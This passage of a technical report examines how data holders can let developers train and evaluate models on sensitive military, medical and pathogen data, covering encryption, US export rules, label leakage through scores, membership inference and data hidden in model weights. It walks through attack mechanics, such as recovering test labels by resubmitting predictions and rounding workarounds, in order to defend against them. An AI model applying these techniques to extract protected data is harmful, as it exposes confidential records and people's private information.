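| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Each data holder, for its own records | The central server and all participants | Each participant; the server if they report them | Enough participants not to collude |
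| Multi-party computation | The data holder | Nobody until the parties combine their shares | Whoever the parties agree on | The parties to follow the rules and keep their shares apart |
| Homomorphic encryption | The data holder | The holder of the key | The holder of the key | The server to calculate correctly |

A data holder that wants to train a large model today has little choice but to use a trusted execution environment and physically secure the building that houses it. Multi-party computation might suit a small adjustment to an existing model if a wait of days is acceptable. For now, homomorphic encryption is more useful for narrow tasks, such as adding up model updates or calculating a few metrics at the end of training.

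### How US law treats encrypted data

Sending sensitive technical data to a server abroad can count as an export, even if nobody there ever looks at it. Two sets of US regulations make exceptions for encrypted data. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (22 CFR 120.54) cover technical data about weapons, and the Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 734.18) cover technology and software with both civilian and military uses.

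Under both sets of regulations, sending or storing the data is not an export if the data are unclassified and protected by end-to-end encryption of a required strength. This means that the data stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt them. An American drone manufacturer may therefore keep encrypted designs on a server in Germany, as long as it keeps the key to itself. It may not deliberately store them in Russia, China or other countries on the regulations' lists. The arms rule also requires the recipient to be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to receive the data. Giving a foreigner the key can require the same permission as giving them the data.

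These provisions were written for storage and transmission, and ordinary training does not fit them. To train a model on the German server, the manufacturer would have to give the server the key, and the server would hold decrypted data in memory. A trusted execution environment is a harder case because the operator never gets the key, but a chip in Germany still decrypts the data. Both regulations allow unencrypted data only inside the sender's or the recipient's "in-country security boundary", and neither specifies whether a protected processor in another country can be part of one. A cautious company would ask the government before relying on a trusted execution environment.

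Homomorphic encryption fits the exception's wording best, because the data stay encrypted throughout and the results go back to the holder of the key. But the arms rule accepts encryption outside the federal standards only if it is at least about as strong as AES-128, a widely used cipher with 128 bits of security. Each bit fewer halves the work an attacker must do. Mihara estimates that his own settings reach at least 129 bits, but that the published settings of ReBoot, an earlier system for encrypted training, reach only about 122. A company that copied ReBoot's settings could therefore fail to qualify for the exception.

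Both exceptions cover only unclassified data, so neither applies to the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data. They also don't determine whether the company may share the trained model, which raises separate export control questions.

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data (28 CFR part 202), most of which took effect in April 2025, applies even to data that has been encrypted or anonymised. The rule is meant to keep Americans' sensitive data away from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and from people and companies linked to them. It covers large collections, such as the genomes of more than 100 people or the health records of more than 10,000. For example, it bars an American company from selling an encrypted copy of such a dataset to a Chinese buyer.

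Encryption does matter for what the rule calls restricted transactions, which include hiring a supplier or an employee with links to one of these countries. A company may go ahead with these if it meets security requirements set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It must combine measures such as removing identifying details, encrypting the data, keeping the keys from the other party and controlling access, so that the other party cannot obtain readable records. CISA lists homomorphic encryption and differential privacy among the techniques that can help. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what is released.

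A US hospital group could thus hire a Chinese-owned cloud company to process 500,000 heart patients' records under homomorphic encryption, provided that it kept the key and met the other requirements. It could not do this with 500,000 genomes, because the rule bans transactions that give such companies access to bulk genomic data, and it defines access without regard to security measures. The rule's definition of human genomic and related data excludes pathogen-specific data embedded in such datasets, so it does little to protect the virus data that Bloomfield and colleagues most want to keep in a sandbox.

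## What performance metrics reveal, and what encrypting them changes

Encryption can hide records from the people who run the computers, but a developer who cannot see the data still needs metrics to find out whether the model works. The sandbox calculates every metric from the hidden records, so each one carries some information about them.

### The numbers a developer needs

During training, the developer watches the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. A common version, the log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over all images. In the earlier two-pixel example, one correction lowered the loss from 0.69 to 0.55. If the loss stops falling, the developer knows that something needs to change.

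After training, the simplest metric is accuracy, the share of test frames the model gets right. The earlier detector made 67 mistakes on 1,000 frames, so its accuracy is 93.3%. That sounds excellent until one notices that a program that never marks anything would score 80%, since only 200 of the frames show a tank. Developers therefore also use precision and recall:

precision = correct marks / all marks = 140 / 147 = 95%

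recall = correct marks / all tanks = 140 / 200 = 70%

False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall. The developer can usually trade one for the other by changing the confidence threshold for marking a frame. More false alarms are acceptable in a system that alerts a human than in one that launches a drone.

Developers also need results broken down by target type. An overall recall of 70% could mean 90% in summer and 20% in snow, and without the breakdown the developer would not know to add winter frames. Some buyers consider such feedback part of the service. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025) announces a British test platform that would assess up to 100 models at once and give suppliers feedback for improving them.

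But breaking down results by target and conditions also reveals what the dataset contains. If the sandbox reports recall for air defence systems at night, the developer learns that the data holder has such footage. A recall of 71.43% is five out of seven, so the test set probably contains seven such frames or a multiple of seven. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence already publishes its main target types, so broad categories reveal little, but finer ones could reveal more. A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, warns that images used for training and evaluation may contain highly sensitive information about tactics, targeting and where units operate. The results are sensitive too, since a list of the targets that a weapon misses would show an enemy how to hide from it.

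### Three meanings of "encrypted metric"

"Encrypted metric" is not a standard technical term. It could describe three arrangements, which hide the score from different people.

| Arrangement | Who cannot read the score | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator calculates the score normally and encrypts it before sending it | Anyone who intercepts the message | The evaluator and the recipient |
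| Protected hardware calculates the score | The cloud operator, if the hardware is secure | Whoever the approved program sends it to |
| The evaluator calculates the score on encrypted numbers | The evaluator and the cloud operator | Whoever holds the key |

The third arrangement would suit a British company that wanted to test a detector against Ukrainian labels without revealing the detector's weak spots to Ukraine. It is also more practical than encrypted training. If the predictions are encrypted and the labels are not, counting the correct predictions takes only additions and subtractions, which are easy to do with homomorphic encryption.

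In all three arrangements, however, the authorised reader learns as much from decrypting a score as from receiving it unencrypted. Someone can still extract hidden labels by submitting predictions of their own choosing and reading the scores that come back. Encryption could even make such an attack harder to notice, because an evaluator who cannot read the predictions or scores cannot see that someone is testing one image at a time.

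Encryption helps more if someone other than the developer is authorised to read the results. A ministry could keep the detailed results and tell the company only whether the model passed. The company would then learn less, but only because the ministry withheld the score.

### How a score gives away a label

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, each with a yes-or-no label for "tank", and the sandbox reports accuracy to three decimals. A dishonest developer first submits "no" for every image. The score is 0.800, so 200 images show tanks. The developer then changes the prediction for the first image to "yes" and submits again. If the score rises to 0.801, the image shows a tank. If the score falls to 0.799, the image does not. Repeating this for the next 998 images reveals every label after 1,000 submissions, since the last label can be worked out from the total number of tanks.

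The harm from recovering labels depends on the data. A company that never sees the video frames gains little from knowing that frame 417 shows a tank. In health research, though, the label may be a diagnosis, and the developer may be able to work out whose it is. Pathogen data could be the worst case, because the genetic sequences of virus variants may be public while the labels record which variants escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues rank functional data of this kind as more hazardous than sequences. A developer who recovered the labels would have the restricted part of the dataset without downloading it.

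A score can also carry information other than labels. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, an official from Ukraine's defence ministry says that developers "submit their training and validation code" to the platform. If a company's own code calculates the score, that code can read the test data and encode parts of it in the number it reports. An accuracy with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, enough to carry almost 10 bits. Extracting a 50-kilobyte image this way would take about 40,000 scores. But if the staff who prepared the data had accidentally left the coordinates of a position in Ukraine in a file, four scores could reveal that position to within a ten-metre square.

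The loss is a much wider channel because the developer may see it at every training step. A run of 100,000 steps that reports a four-byte number at each step could carry 400 kilobytes, or eight such images. A data holder can narrow both channels by calculating the metrics with its own code and showing only occasional, rounded loss values.

It is unclear whether Ukraine does this. UNITED24 Media reports that major firms audit the platform's security every year, which is more outside scrutiny than the ministry's announcements mention. It does not name the firms or say whether they examine what information the scores could reveal.

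### Why approximate scores still leak

The obvious way to limit what scores reveal is to make them less exact. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied how far this helps. In their model, a database holds one secret bit per person, such as whether someone has a disease. An attacker can ask how many people in a chosen group have the disease, and receives an answer with some error. Accuracy scores work the same way because a developer who changes the predictions for a group of images from "no" to "yes" can calculate from the change in the score how many images in the group show tanks.

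*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two main results. In the first, the attacker asks about every possible group in a database of, say, 1,000 people, and each answer is wrong by no more than 50. The attacker then picks any list of secret bits that fits all the answers to within 50, and that list must be right about at least 800 people.

If the list were wrong about more than 200 people, it would either miss more than 100 who have the disease or include more than 100 who do not. For that group, the true count and the list's count would differ by more than 100, so no answer could be within 50 of both. Since the attacker asked about every group, they would have ruled the list out when they checked it against the answer for this one.

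The second result is more practical, since nobody can ask about all 2^1000 possible groups. An attacker who asks about roughly as many random groups as there are people can recover most of the bits with standard software, provided the errors are well below the square root of the number of people. For 1,000 test images, the square root is about 32, or 3.2 percentage points of accuracy. This is only a rough guide because the theorem doesn't specify the exact constants, but it suggests that a data holder who allows a thousand submissions would need to blur the scores by several percentage points.

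These attacks also work in practice. Some of the post's authors reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent this. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a larger reconstruction, which led it to adopt differential privacy for data from its 2020 census. Cohen and colleagues quote a warning from Dwork and Roth's textbook that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy".

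### Log-loss leaks faster

Accuracy counts right and wrong answers, whereas log-loss also depends on the exact probabilities a developer submits. The developer can choose probabilities that give every combination of labels a different score. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two images and three possible labels for each. Depending on its label, the first image produces a loss of 2, 1 or about 0.7, and the second a loss of 8, 4 or about 0.02. If the average is 3, the two losses add up to 6, which is possible only as 2 plus 4, so a single score reveals both labels.

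Whitehill tried the method in a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Contestants had to sort 512 cervical scans into three categories and could check their log-loss five times a day. He tested up to six images at a time and recovered all 512 labels in 98 rounds, which takes about 20 days at that limit. He briefly ranked fourth out of 848 without training a model or downloading any scans.

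Later attacks need even fewer scores. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that one score can reveal every label in a dataset if the computer works with unlimited precision. It also presents versions of the attack for limited precision, which is all that real scores have, and for scores with added noise. A follow-up by the same team, *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), extends the attack to many other loss functions and to any level of noise, still with a single score. Finding suitable predictions can be extremely hard computationally, but once an attacker has them, a small addition to an ordinary neural network is enough to carry out the attack. The modified network looks harmless, so someone reviewing a company's code before it runs could easily miss the attack.

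The attack on log-loss depends on extreme probabilities, since a model that gives the correct answer a probability close to zero receives an enormous loss. A data holder can limit the attack by raising all very small probabilities to a set minimum. Kaggle did so, but its minimum was around 10⁻¹⁵, which was still low enough for Whitehill's attack to work. It would be safer not to report log-loss on the test set.

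### Rounding and submission limits

If the sandbox rounds accuracy to two decimals, changing one prediction in 1,000 usually leaves the displayed score the same. The developer can get around this by first moving the true score to a rounding boundary. Starting at 0.800, the developer changes predictions to "yes" one at a time. Only a fifth of the images show tanks, so most of these changes are wrong, and after about ten of them the displayed score is likely to drop from 0.80 to 0.79. Undoing the last change brings the true accuracy back to 0.795, which rounds to 0.80. Changing any untested prediction then lowers the displayed score if the image has no tank and leaves it unchanged if it has one. Getting around the rounding takes perhaps a dozen extra submissions.

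Rounding scores more coarsely protects the labels better. Whitehill simulated a harder version of his attack, in which the score depended on a hidden quarter of 2,048 test examples. He recovered 93.6% of the labels with five decimals, 59.4% with three, and 38.8% with one, not much better than the 33.3% he could expect from guessing. But a log-loss rounded to one decimal is also of little use to an honest developer, who could not tell 0.26 from 0.34.

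How well a submission limit protects the labels depends on the total number of submissions it allows. Kaggle's daily limit delayed Whitehill by a few weeks, which would hardly matter to a foreign intelligence service. A lifetime limit is stricter. If a company may receive 20 accuracy scores with three decimals, the scores can carry about 200 bits in total, far too few to determine all 1,000 yes-or-no labels. But 20 log-loss scores might be enough to recover them all.

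Companies can also pool their scores. About 30 Ukrainian companies use Avengers Labs and up to 12 British ones may join them, so a limit of 20 submissions each would allow 840 in total. Honest companies have little reason to share results with competitors, but a hostile state that secretly controlled two companies could double its allowance. A cautious data holder would therefore limit submissions per test set as well as per company, and replace the test set when its limit is reached.

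### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed releasing a new score only when a model beats the same developer's previous best by a set margin. If the previous best is 0.80 and the margin is 0.01, a model that scores 0.805 is reported as 0.80, while one that scores 0.83 is reported as 0.83. Changing a single prediction no longer visibly changes the score.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep contest rankings reliable. Contestants can inflate their scores by submitting random guesses, keeping those that get more than half the labels right, and taking a majority vote of them for each label. Each kept guess is slightly better than chance by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. In a simulation with 4,000 labels, this produced misleadingly good scores under Kaggle's usual system but only a small error under the Ladder. Honest contestants lost little, as the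 ranking hardly changed when Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest.

Protecting a contest's rankings is easier than keeping its labels secret. Kaggle's final ranking in the cervical-scan contest included images that the earlier scores had not covered, and Whitehill fell from fourth place to 225th, but he still had all 512 labels.

The Ladder limits the leak, and the proof in Blum and Hardt's paper can be used to estimate by how much. For a margin η and t submissions, the answers can reveal at most (1/η + 2) × log2(4t/η) bits. With 1,000 submissions and a margin of 0.1, this is about 183 bits, so most of 1,000 labels would stay hidden. But a developer whose detector had already reached 93.3% could never see another improvement. With a more useful margin of 0.01, the limit rises to about 1,900 bits, which is more than the labels contain, so it no longer guarantees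 that any of them stay hidden.

A second version of the Ladder calculates the required margin from the differences between the new model and the old one. On 1,000 images, correcting one prediction doesn't change the score, but correcting two does, because the gain of 0.002 exceeds the required 0.0014. An attacker who starts by answering "no" for every image can therefore change predictions two at a time, and a new score means that both images show tanks. Having several accounts also helps the attacker. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

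Dwork, Feldman and others published a related method, the reusable holdout, the same year. It compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden test data. If the two are close, the developer receives only the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the test data. Otherwise, the developer receives the test score with random noise added. The reusable holdout was also meant to prevent misleading results, but it adds noise using differential privacy, which does guarantee secrecy.

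### Differential privacy

Even when access controls successfully restrict who may use the data, accurate statistics can still expose individuals. Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that differential privacy aims to prevent this by adding enough randomness that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular record was in the dataset or what it contained.

Formally, let M be a method that turns a dataset into a published result with some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

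P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A small ε means that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. With ε = 0.1, no result can become more than about 1.105 times as likely. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that an image shows a tank can be at most 52.5% sure after seeing the score, even if they know every other label.

To achieve this for accuracy, the data holder first works out the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the score. For 1,000 images it is 0.001. The data holder then adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose scale is

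sensitivity / ε = 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01

A true accuracy of 0.933 might appear as 0.926 or 0.945. The developer can no longer read a label from a change of 0.001.

The guarantee weakens with every score. Someone who submits the same model 100 times, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers to remove most of the noise. Under basic composition, the simplest way to add up the risk, 100 scores with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 10. In the worst case, the attacker who started at 50% could be more than 99.99% sure. Tighter accounting brings the total down to just under 6 if the data holder accepts a one in 100,000 allowance for the guarantee to fail, but that is still a weak guarantee. To keep the total at 1 under basic composition, the data holder would need to add noise with a scale of 0.1 to every score, which would make most of the scores useless.

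Differential privacy also protects one record at a time, but a secret may appear in many records. If 100 test frames come from one flight over a hidden depot, the guarantee for the whole flight is weaker, with ε multiplied by 100. Differential privacy is not meant to hide facts about the dataset as a whole, so a developer could still learn from noisy scores that every model struggles with a new kind of camouflage. It can also limit what a model retains if the developer adds noise during training, but noise on the scores does not protect the weights.

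### What the safeguards cost honest developers

Preventing every leak is easy if the metrics don't have to be useful. Dwork and Naor note in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that releasing only random noise clearly protects privacy, so usefulness has to be defined as well as privacy.

Suppose an honest company improves its detector's accuracy from 0.933 to 0.938. With Laplace noise of scale 0.01 added to both scores, the better model would score lower about 38% of the time. The company could submit both models repeatedly and average the results, but this would use up its allowance. However, the scores were less precise than they looked even without noise. Such a detector's accuracy, measured on 1,000 randomly chosen frames, is uncertain by about 0.8 percentage points, because a different 1,000 frames would give a slightly different score.

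Noise distorts results most when they are broken down by target type. If only 20 test frames show air defence systems in snow, one frame can change the number of misses by one, so ε = 0.1 requires noise with a scale of ten misses. The company would learn almost nothing about the targets it most needs help with. Combining rare types into a larger category would make the results more reliable but less informative.

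Large datasets mostly avoid this problem. If Ukraine set aside 100,000 of its 5 million frames for testing, one label could change the accuracy by only 0.00001. The same ε would then require noise with a scale of 0.0001, which is too little for a developer to notice. Ukraine could also give detailed results on old frames that no longer reveal much, and report only a pass or fail on recent ones. A laboratory with measurements on 200 virus variants could do neither, because the noise on a single score would have a scale of 0.05, or five percentage points, and its old measurements would be as dangerous as its new ones.

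## How a trained model can carry training data out

Even a data holder that reports no metrics can lose data through the finished model. An outsider may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), or recover whole examples that the model memorised by accident. A dishonest developer may also hide records in the weights. These attacks need different kinds of access and recover very different amounts of data, and much of the evidence comes from models quite unlike a tank detector.

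### Telling whether a frame was in the training data

SACRO-ML uses membership inference attacks to test models before export. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which the attacker receives one example, queries the model and guesses whether the example was in the training data, with random guessing being right half the time.

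Membership inference works because a model usually gives more confident and consistent answers on its training examples. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, tested the attack on object detectors. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, each with a confidence score, and then keeps the best one. The boxes tend to agree more closely on training images. Park and Kang trained their own detectors on similar images, used them to train a second model to recognize this agreement, and then applied that model to the target detectors to infer which images they had been trained on.

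The attack was right between 62% and 74% of the time for detectors with normal training. Developers usually show a detector flipped, cropped and recoloured versions of each image, so that it learns to recognise the object instead of memorising the image. When Park and Kang used only flipping, the detector performed much worse on new images and the attack was right 90% of the time. Good training therefore reduces the leak but doesn't remove it. One detector, which found text in photographs, scored almost as well on new images as on its training images (88.5 against 90.8 out of 100), and the attack was still right 67% of the time.

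These percentages can make the attack sound more useful than it is. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 frames, ten of which were in the training data, and a method that is right 71% of the time on both training and non-training frames. It would flag about seven of the ten training frames, but also about 287 of the other 990, so only about 2% of the flagged frames would be training frames. For this reason, testers now prefer to measure how many training examples an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few others, according to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025). Park and Kang do not report that figure, and no newer attack on detectors seems to have replaced theirs.

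The attacker must already have the frame, the model's answers and a supply of similar images. When Park and Kang trained their attack on ordinary photographs instead of similar images, it did no better than chance on the text detector. The need for similar images would hardly hold back Russia, which has plenty of footage of the same battlefield. An attacker who has the model's weights can do better. Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBoost*, improved existing attacks on image classifiers by examining what happens inside the model. Someone who recovers a crashed drone could do this, but a remote user could not. The attacks also need less computing power than they did. The strongest used to require hundreds of imitation models, but Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, report better results with less than 5% of the computation.

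After all this effort, the attacker learns only one fact about a picture they already have. This would usually matter less on a battlefield than in the HIV study, although Russia might learn, for example, that Ukraine had captured and used a video from a Russian drone.

### Recovering examples that the model memorised

Memorisation is more serious because the attacker may learn something new. It can happen even when a model is trained carefully. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) showed that language models memorise rare, random pieces of text long before they reach their best performance, so stopping training early does not prevent it. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) finds the same tendency in models that predict where people will go next. In the dataset with the most regular movements, the model rated the true journey as more likely than at least 90% of the alternatives in 67% of cases, compared with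 10% expected by chance. A model trained to predict the movements of an army's supply trucks might reveal their past routes in the same way.

A model can also retain details that have nothing to do with its task. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this by adding invented personal details to pictures and training a model that handles both images and text on an unrelated task. After 100 passes over the data, the model's errors could be used to distinguish the detail paired with a person from somebody else's about 70% of the time. Nobody appears to have repeated this with a detector. But drone video often has on-screen text, such as height or coordinates, which a data holder can easily crop out before training.

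The clearest cases of models reproducing whole training images involve image generators. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports recovering up to 698 training images from a model that builds a picture piece by piece, though the attackers had to supply part of each image first. An earlier attack on diffusion models, another kind of generator, required generating 175 million pictures to find 50 memorised ones. Neither result carries over directly to a detector, which outputs boxes and scores rather than pictures.

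The nearest equivalent for classifiers is model inversion, which *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) defines as using access to a trained model to reconstruct training examples or infer private characteristics. Usually, software adjusts an artificial image until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen category. How well this works is disputed. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tried three such methods and got recognisable handwritten digits, but the faces were smoothed or distorted and did not match particular training images. One method took up to 49 hours for a single batch of faces. However, Kim and colleagues were introducing a rival attack, so they had little reason to get the best out of the older ones. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) made simple changes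 to the attack and found that models leaked training faces at 1.16 to 6.59 times the rate that standard tests suggest. The increases were biggest in models whose defences were said to give the strongest privacy.

Faces are an unusually easy target because a face-recognition model has a category for each person, so an image typical of the category is a picture of that person. A detector has one category for thousands of tanks, so the same attack would probably produce a generic tank rather than the frame showing a particular tank beside a particular village. No one appears to have recovered whole training frames from an honestly trained detector. The risk would be highest for a small model trained on very few images. *Transpose Attack* (Amit, Levy and Mirsky, 2023) reports that researchers have extracted complete examples from tiny networks trained on a few hundred, although the attacker cannot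 control which examples a model retains.

Making a military detector harder to fool may make these leaks worse. An enemy will try to mislead it with painted patterns, so developers may train it on deliberately misleading images. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of vehicle cameras, reports that models trained this way are more vulnerable to membership inference. Smith and colleagues also find that models more resistant to deception tend to leak more in reconstruction attacks, and they don't know whether a practical defence can avoid this trade-off.

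### Hiding records in the weights on purpose

A dishonest developer who controls the training program can choose which records the weights will carry, rather than rely on what the model happens to retain, and recover them once the model is outside. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov first demonstrated this in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017). They recovered 70% of a collection of 10,000 documents from the weights of a text classifier. They also recovered 17 complete faces from a model that only classified faces by gender, by querying it without access to its weights. Both models were about as accurate as honest ones, so they would have passed the usual performance test.

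Amit and colleagues later recovered all 60,000 images in a collection of handwritten digits from one model, and about 21,000 faces from another. The stolen faces were good enough to train a new model, which scored 64.3, compared with 65.6 for one trained on the originals. Adding random noise to the weights, too little to affect performance, destroyed data hidden by several older methods but left data hidden by this one almost intact. The team also built a detection test, designed to find signs of only this method. It separated tampered models from clean ones perfectly for four of five model types and nearly perfectly for the fifth.

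Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) have since shown the same risk for the kind of sandbox that hospitals use. In *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, they hid 100 CT or MRI scans in exported models. Adding noise to the weights defeated the basic attack, but an attacker who expected the noise could still get out 42 MRI scans, or four of the larger CT scans, in a model of about 626 megabytes.

Members of the same French group then proposed a stronger defence in Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*. The data holder trains the model a little further before release, to disrupt any data hidden in the weights. On a standard measure of similarity, where 100 means identical, scores fell from 71 to 13 for stolen chest X-rays and from 96 to 12 for stolen skin images. The extra training usually did little harm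 to the model's performance, but one X-ray model did not recover. The researchers warned that attackers would adapt.

A year later, the same team's *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model of only 30 megabytes could hold approximate copies of up to 99 brain scans, or about 15,000 image slices. In a test with fewer images, the team's own earlier defence lowered the similarity only from 83 to 68. The images survived the removal of 40% of the weights. They also survived rounding the weights to four bits, so the rounding that defeats the last-byte trick does not stop this method. A statistical comparison with a clean model showed little difference. The tampered model did its official job slightly worse, scoring 73.9 instead of 77, but a checker without a clean model for comparison would not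 notice the drop. The team did not test whether anyone could identify a patient or make a diagnosis from the copies.

A developer may not know that its model carries training data out. Kim and colleagues gave 30 final-year computing students a training program in which they had hidden code that stores training images in the model. One student found the code, with the help of an AI code-review tool. The students had little experience with this kind of model, so a specialist reviewer should do better, but an honest company could easily bring such software into a sandbox without noticing. Kim and colleagues also claim that the tampering hardly changes the statistics of the weights. In their own results, however, the spread of the weights halved on one of three datasets, which a data holder with several clean models for comparison might have noticed.

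### How much data fits in a model

A file cannot hold more information than its size allows, which limits the size of both accidental and deliberate leaks. If each of Ukraine's 5 million frames takes up 100 kilobytes, the whole collection is 500 gigabytes.

| | Small detector | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 10 million | 7 billion |
| Size of each weight | 32 bits (4 bytes) | 16 bits (2 bytes) |
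| Size of the file | 40 megabytes | 14 gigabytes |
| Frames that would fit | 400 | 140,000 |
| Share of the collection | 0.008% | 2.8% |

These limits overstate how many exact copies a model could hold, because a file full of frames would have no room for a working detector. Rough copies take up much less space. The brain scans from 2026 needed only about 2 kilobytes per slice. At that rate the small detector could hold 20,000 frames, or 0.4% of the collection, but the large model could in theory hold 7 million, more than the whole collection. Drone frames would probably need more space, because they vary much more than brain scans, which resemble one another and have large black areas. Still, a data holder should not treat 2.8% as a firm limit for a large model.

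A small detector therefore cannot carry out the whole database, but a spy could use it to carry out the most useful items. Four hundred frames could cover every attack on one type of air defence system. Several exports could together remove much more, so a data holder needs to count them. Amit and colleagues estimate that ten exports would have been enough to remove their entire collection of some 160,000 faces.

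Some sensitive data also takes up far less space than an image. A position accurate to ten metres takes about five bytes, so the positions of all 5 million frames would take about 25 megabytes and fit inside the small detector's file. Removing coordinates before training protects them better than any check on the model before it leaves the sandbox.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy can apply to training as well as to scores. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It works with gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, for how strongly and in which direction that example would change each weight. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and corrects the weights accordingly. DP-SGD adds some steps, which *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning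 (Extended Version)* (2025) describes:

1. The program picks a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates each example's gradient separately and clips it. If the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) is more than a set limit C, the program shrinks it to C. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
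3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to each total. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where a larger σ gives more privacy.
4. It divides the noisy totals by the batch size and corrects the weights.
5. It adds the privacy loss from this round to a running total, and training stops when the total reaches the agreed ε.

Suppose a batch has 100 frames and each pushes a certain weight by 0.6. The total is 60, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly changes it. If only one unusual frame pushes that weight, its 0.6 is hard to distinguish from the noise. The model can therefore learn what many frames have in common, but very little about any one of them.

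As with repeated scores, the privacy losses add up from round to round (*DataGuard*, 2026). A frame left out of a batch cannot affect that round, so better accounting methods give much lower totals than simple addition. Every other calculation on the private data also counts, including accuracy metrics, according to *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026). No later analysis of the weights can weaken the guarantee, so the data holder can release them. Google trained its language model VaultGemma with differential privacy, and Meta publishes software for DP-SGD. But the guarantee depends on the mathematics behind it, and *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) argues that the standard analysis of DP-SGD needs correcting.

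The main drawback is the loss of accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so guessing is right 10% of the time. The ordinary classifier that Amit and colleagues used was right 95% of the time. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports an accuracy of 56.4% with DP-SGD and an ε of 1. Its own method reaches 83%, but it protects only the images, not the labels. That would be inadequate for pathogen data, where the labels may be the most dangerous part.

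Differential privacy reduces accuracy most when the dataset is small. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), a classifier trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 was right 52.5% of the time without privacy and 11.5% with DP-SGD at the same ε, barely better than guessing. Accuracy reached about 54% when the researchers fine-tuned an existing image generator on the private photographs with differential privacy, then trained the classifier on the generator's images. This presumably helped because the generator had already been trained on images of everyday objects, so it might help less with thermal images of a Shahed drone.

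The only detector result among these studies, from Park and Kang, is harder to interpret. When they added noise during training, their attack's accuracy fell from 71% to 50%, which is chance, and the detector's score on new images fell from 74.3 to 67.3. But the ε they calculated was 387 million, which is too large to guarantee anything, so the result shows only that the noise stopped this particular attack. With less noise, the attack was still right 69% of the time.

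Training also takes longer, because the program has to clip each example's gradient separately. Estimates of the slowdown vary with the model and the quality of the code. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* cites 10 to 30 times. *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2024) measures 2.6 to 8 times, but improvements remove most of that difference, so time is a smaller problem than accuracy.

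### Which safeguard stops which leak

A data holder that cannot accept such a loss of accuracy has other options, but they protect against different things.

| Safeguard | Membership inference and memorisation | Deliberate hiding | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak tests before release | Measure the attacks that the tester tries | Can miss new methods | A pass proves little |
| A smaller model | May reduce them | Limits the amount, not the choice | The model may perform worse |
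| Training run by the data holder | Little effect | Prevents it only with the data holder's own code | Less freedom for the developer |
| Answers instead of weights | Harder, but still possible | Much slower | Needs a connection to a server |
| DP-SGD | Limits them, if ε is small | Should limit it if the data holder's own code does all the training | Lower accuracy |

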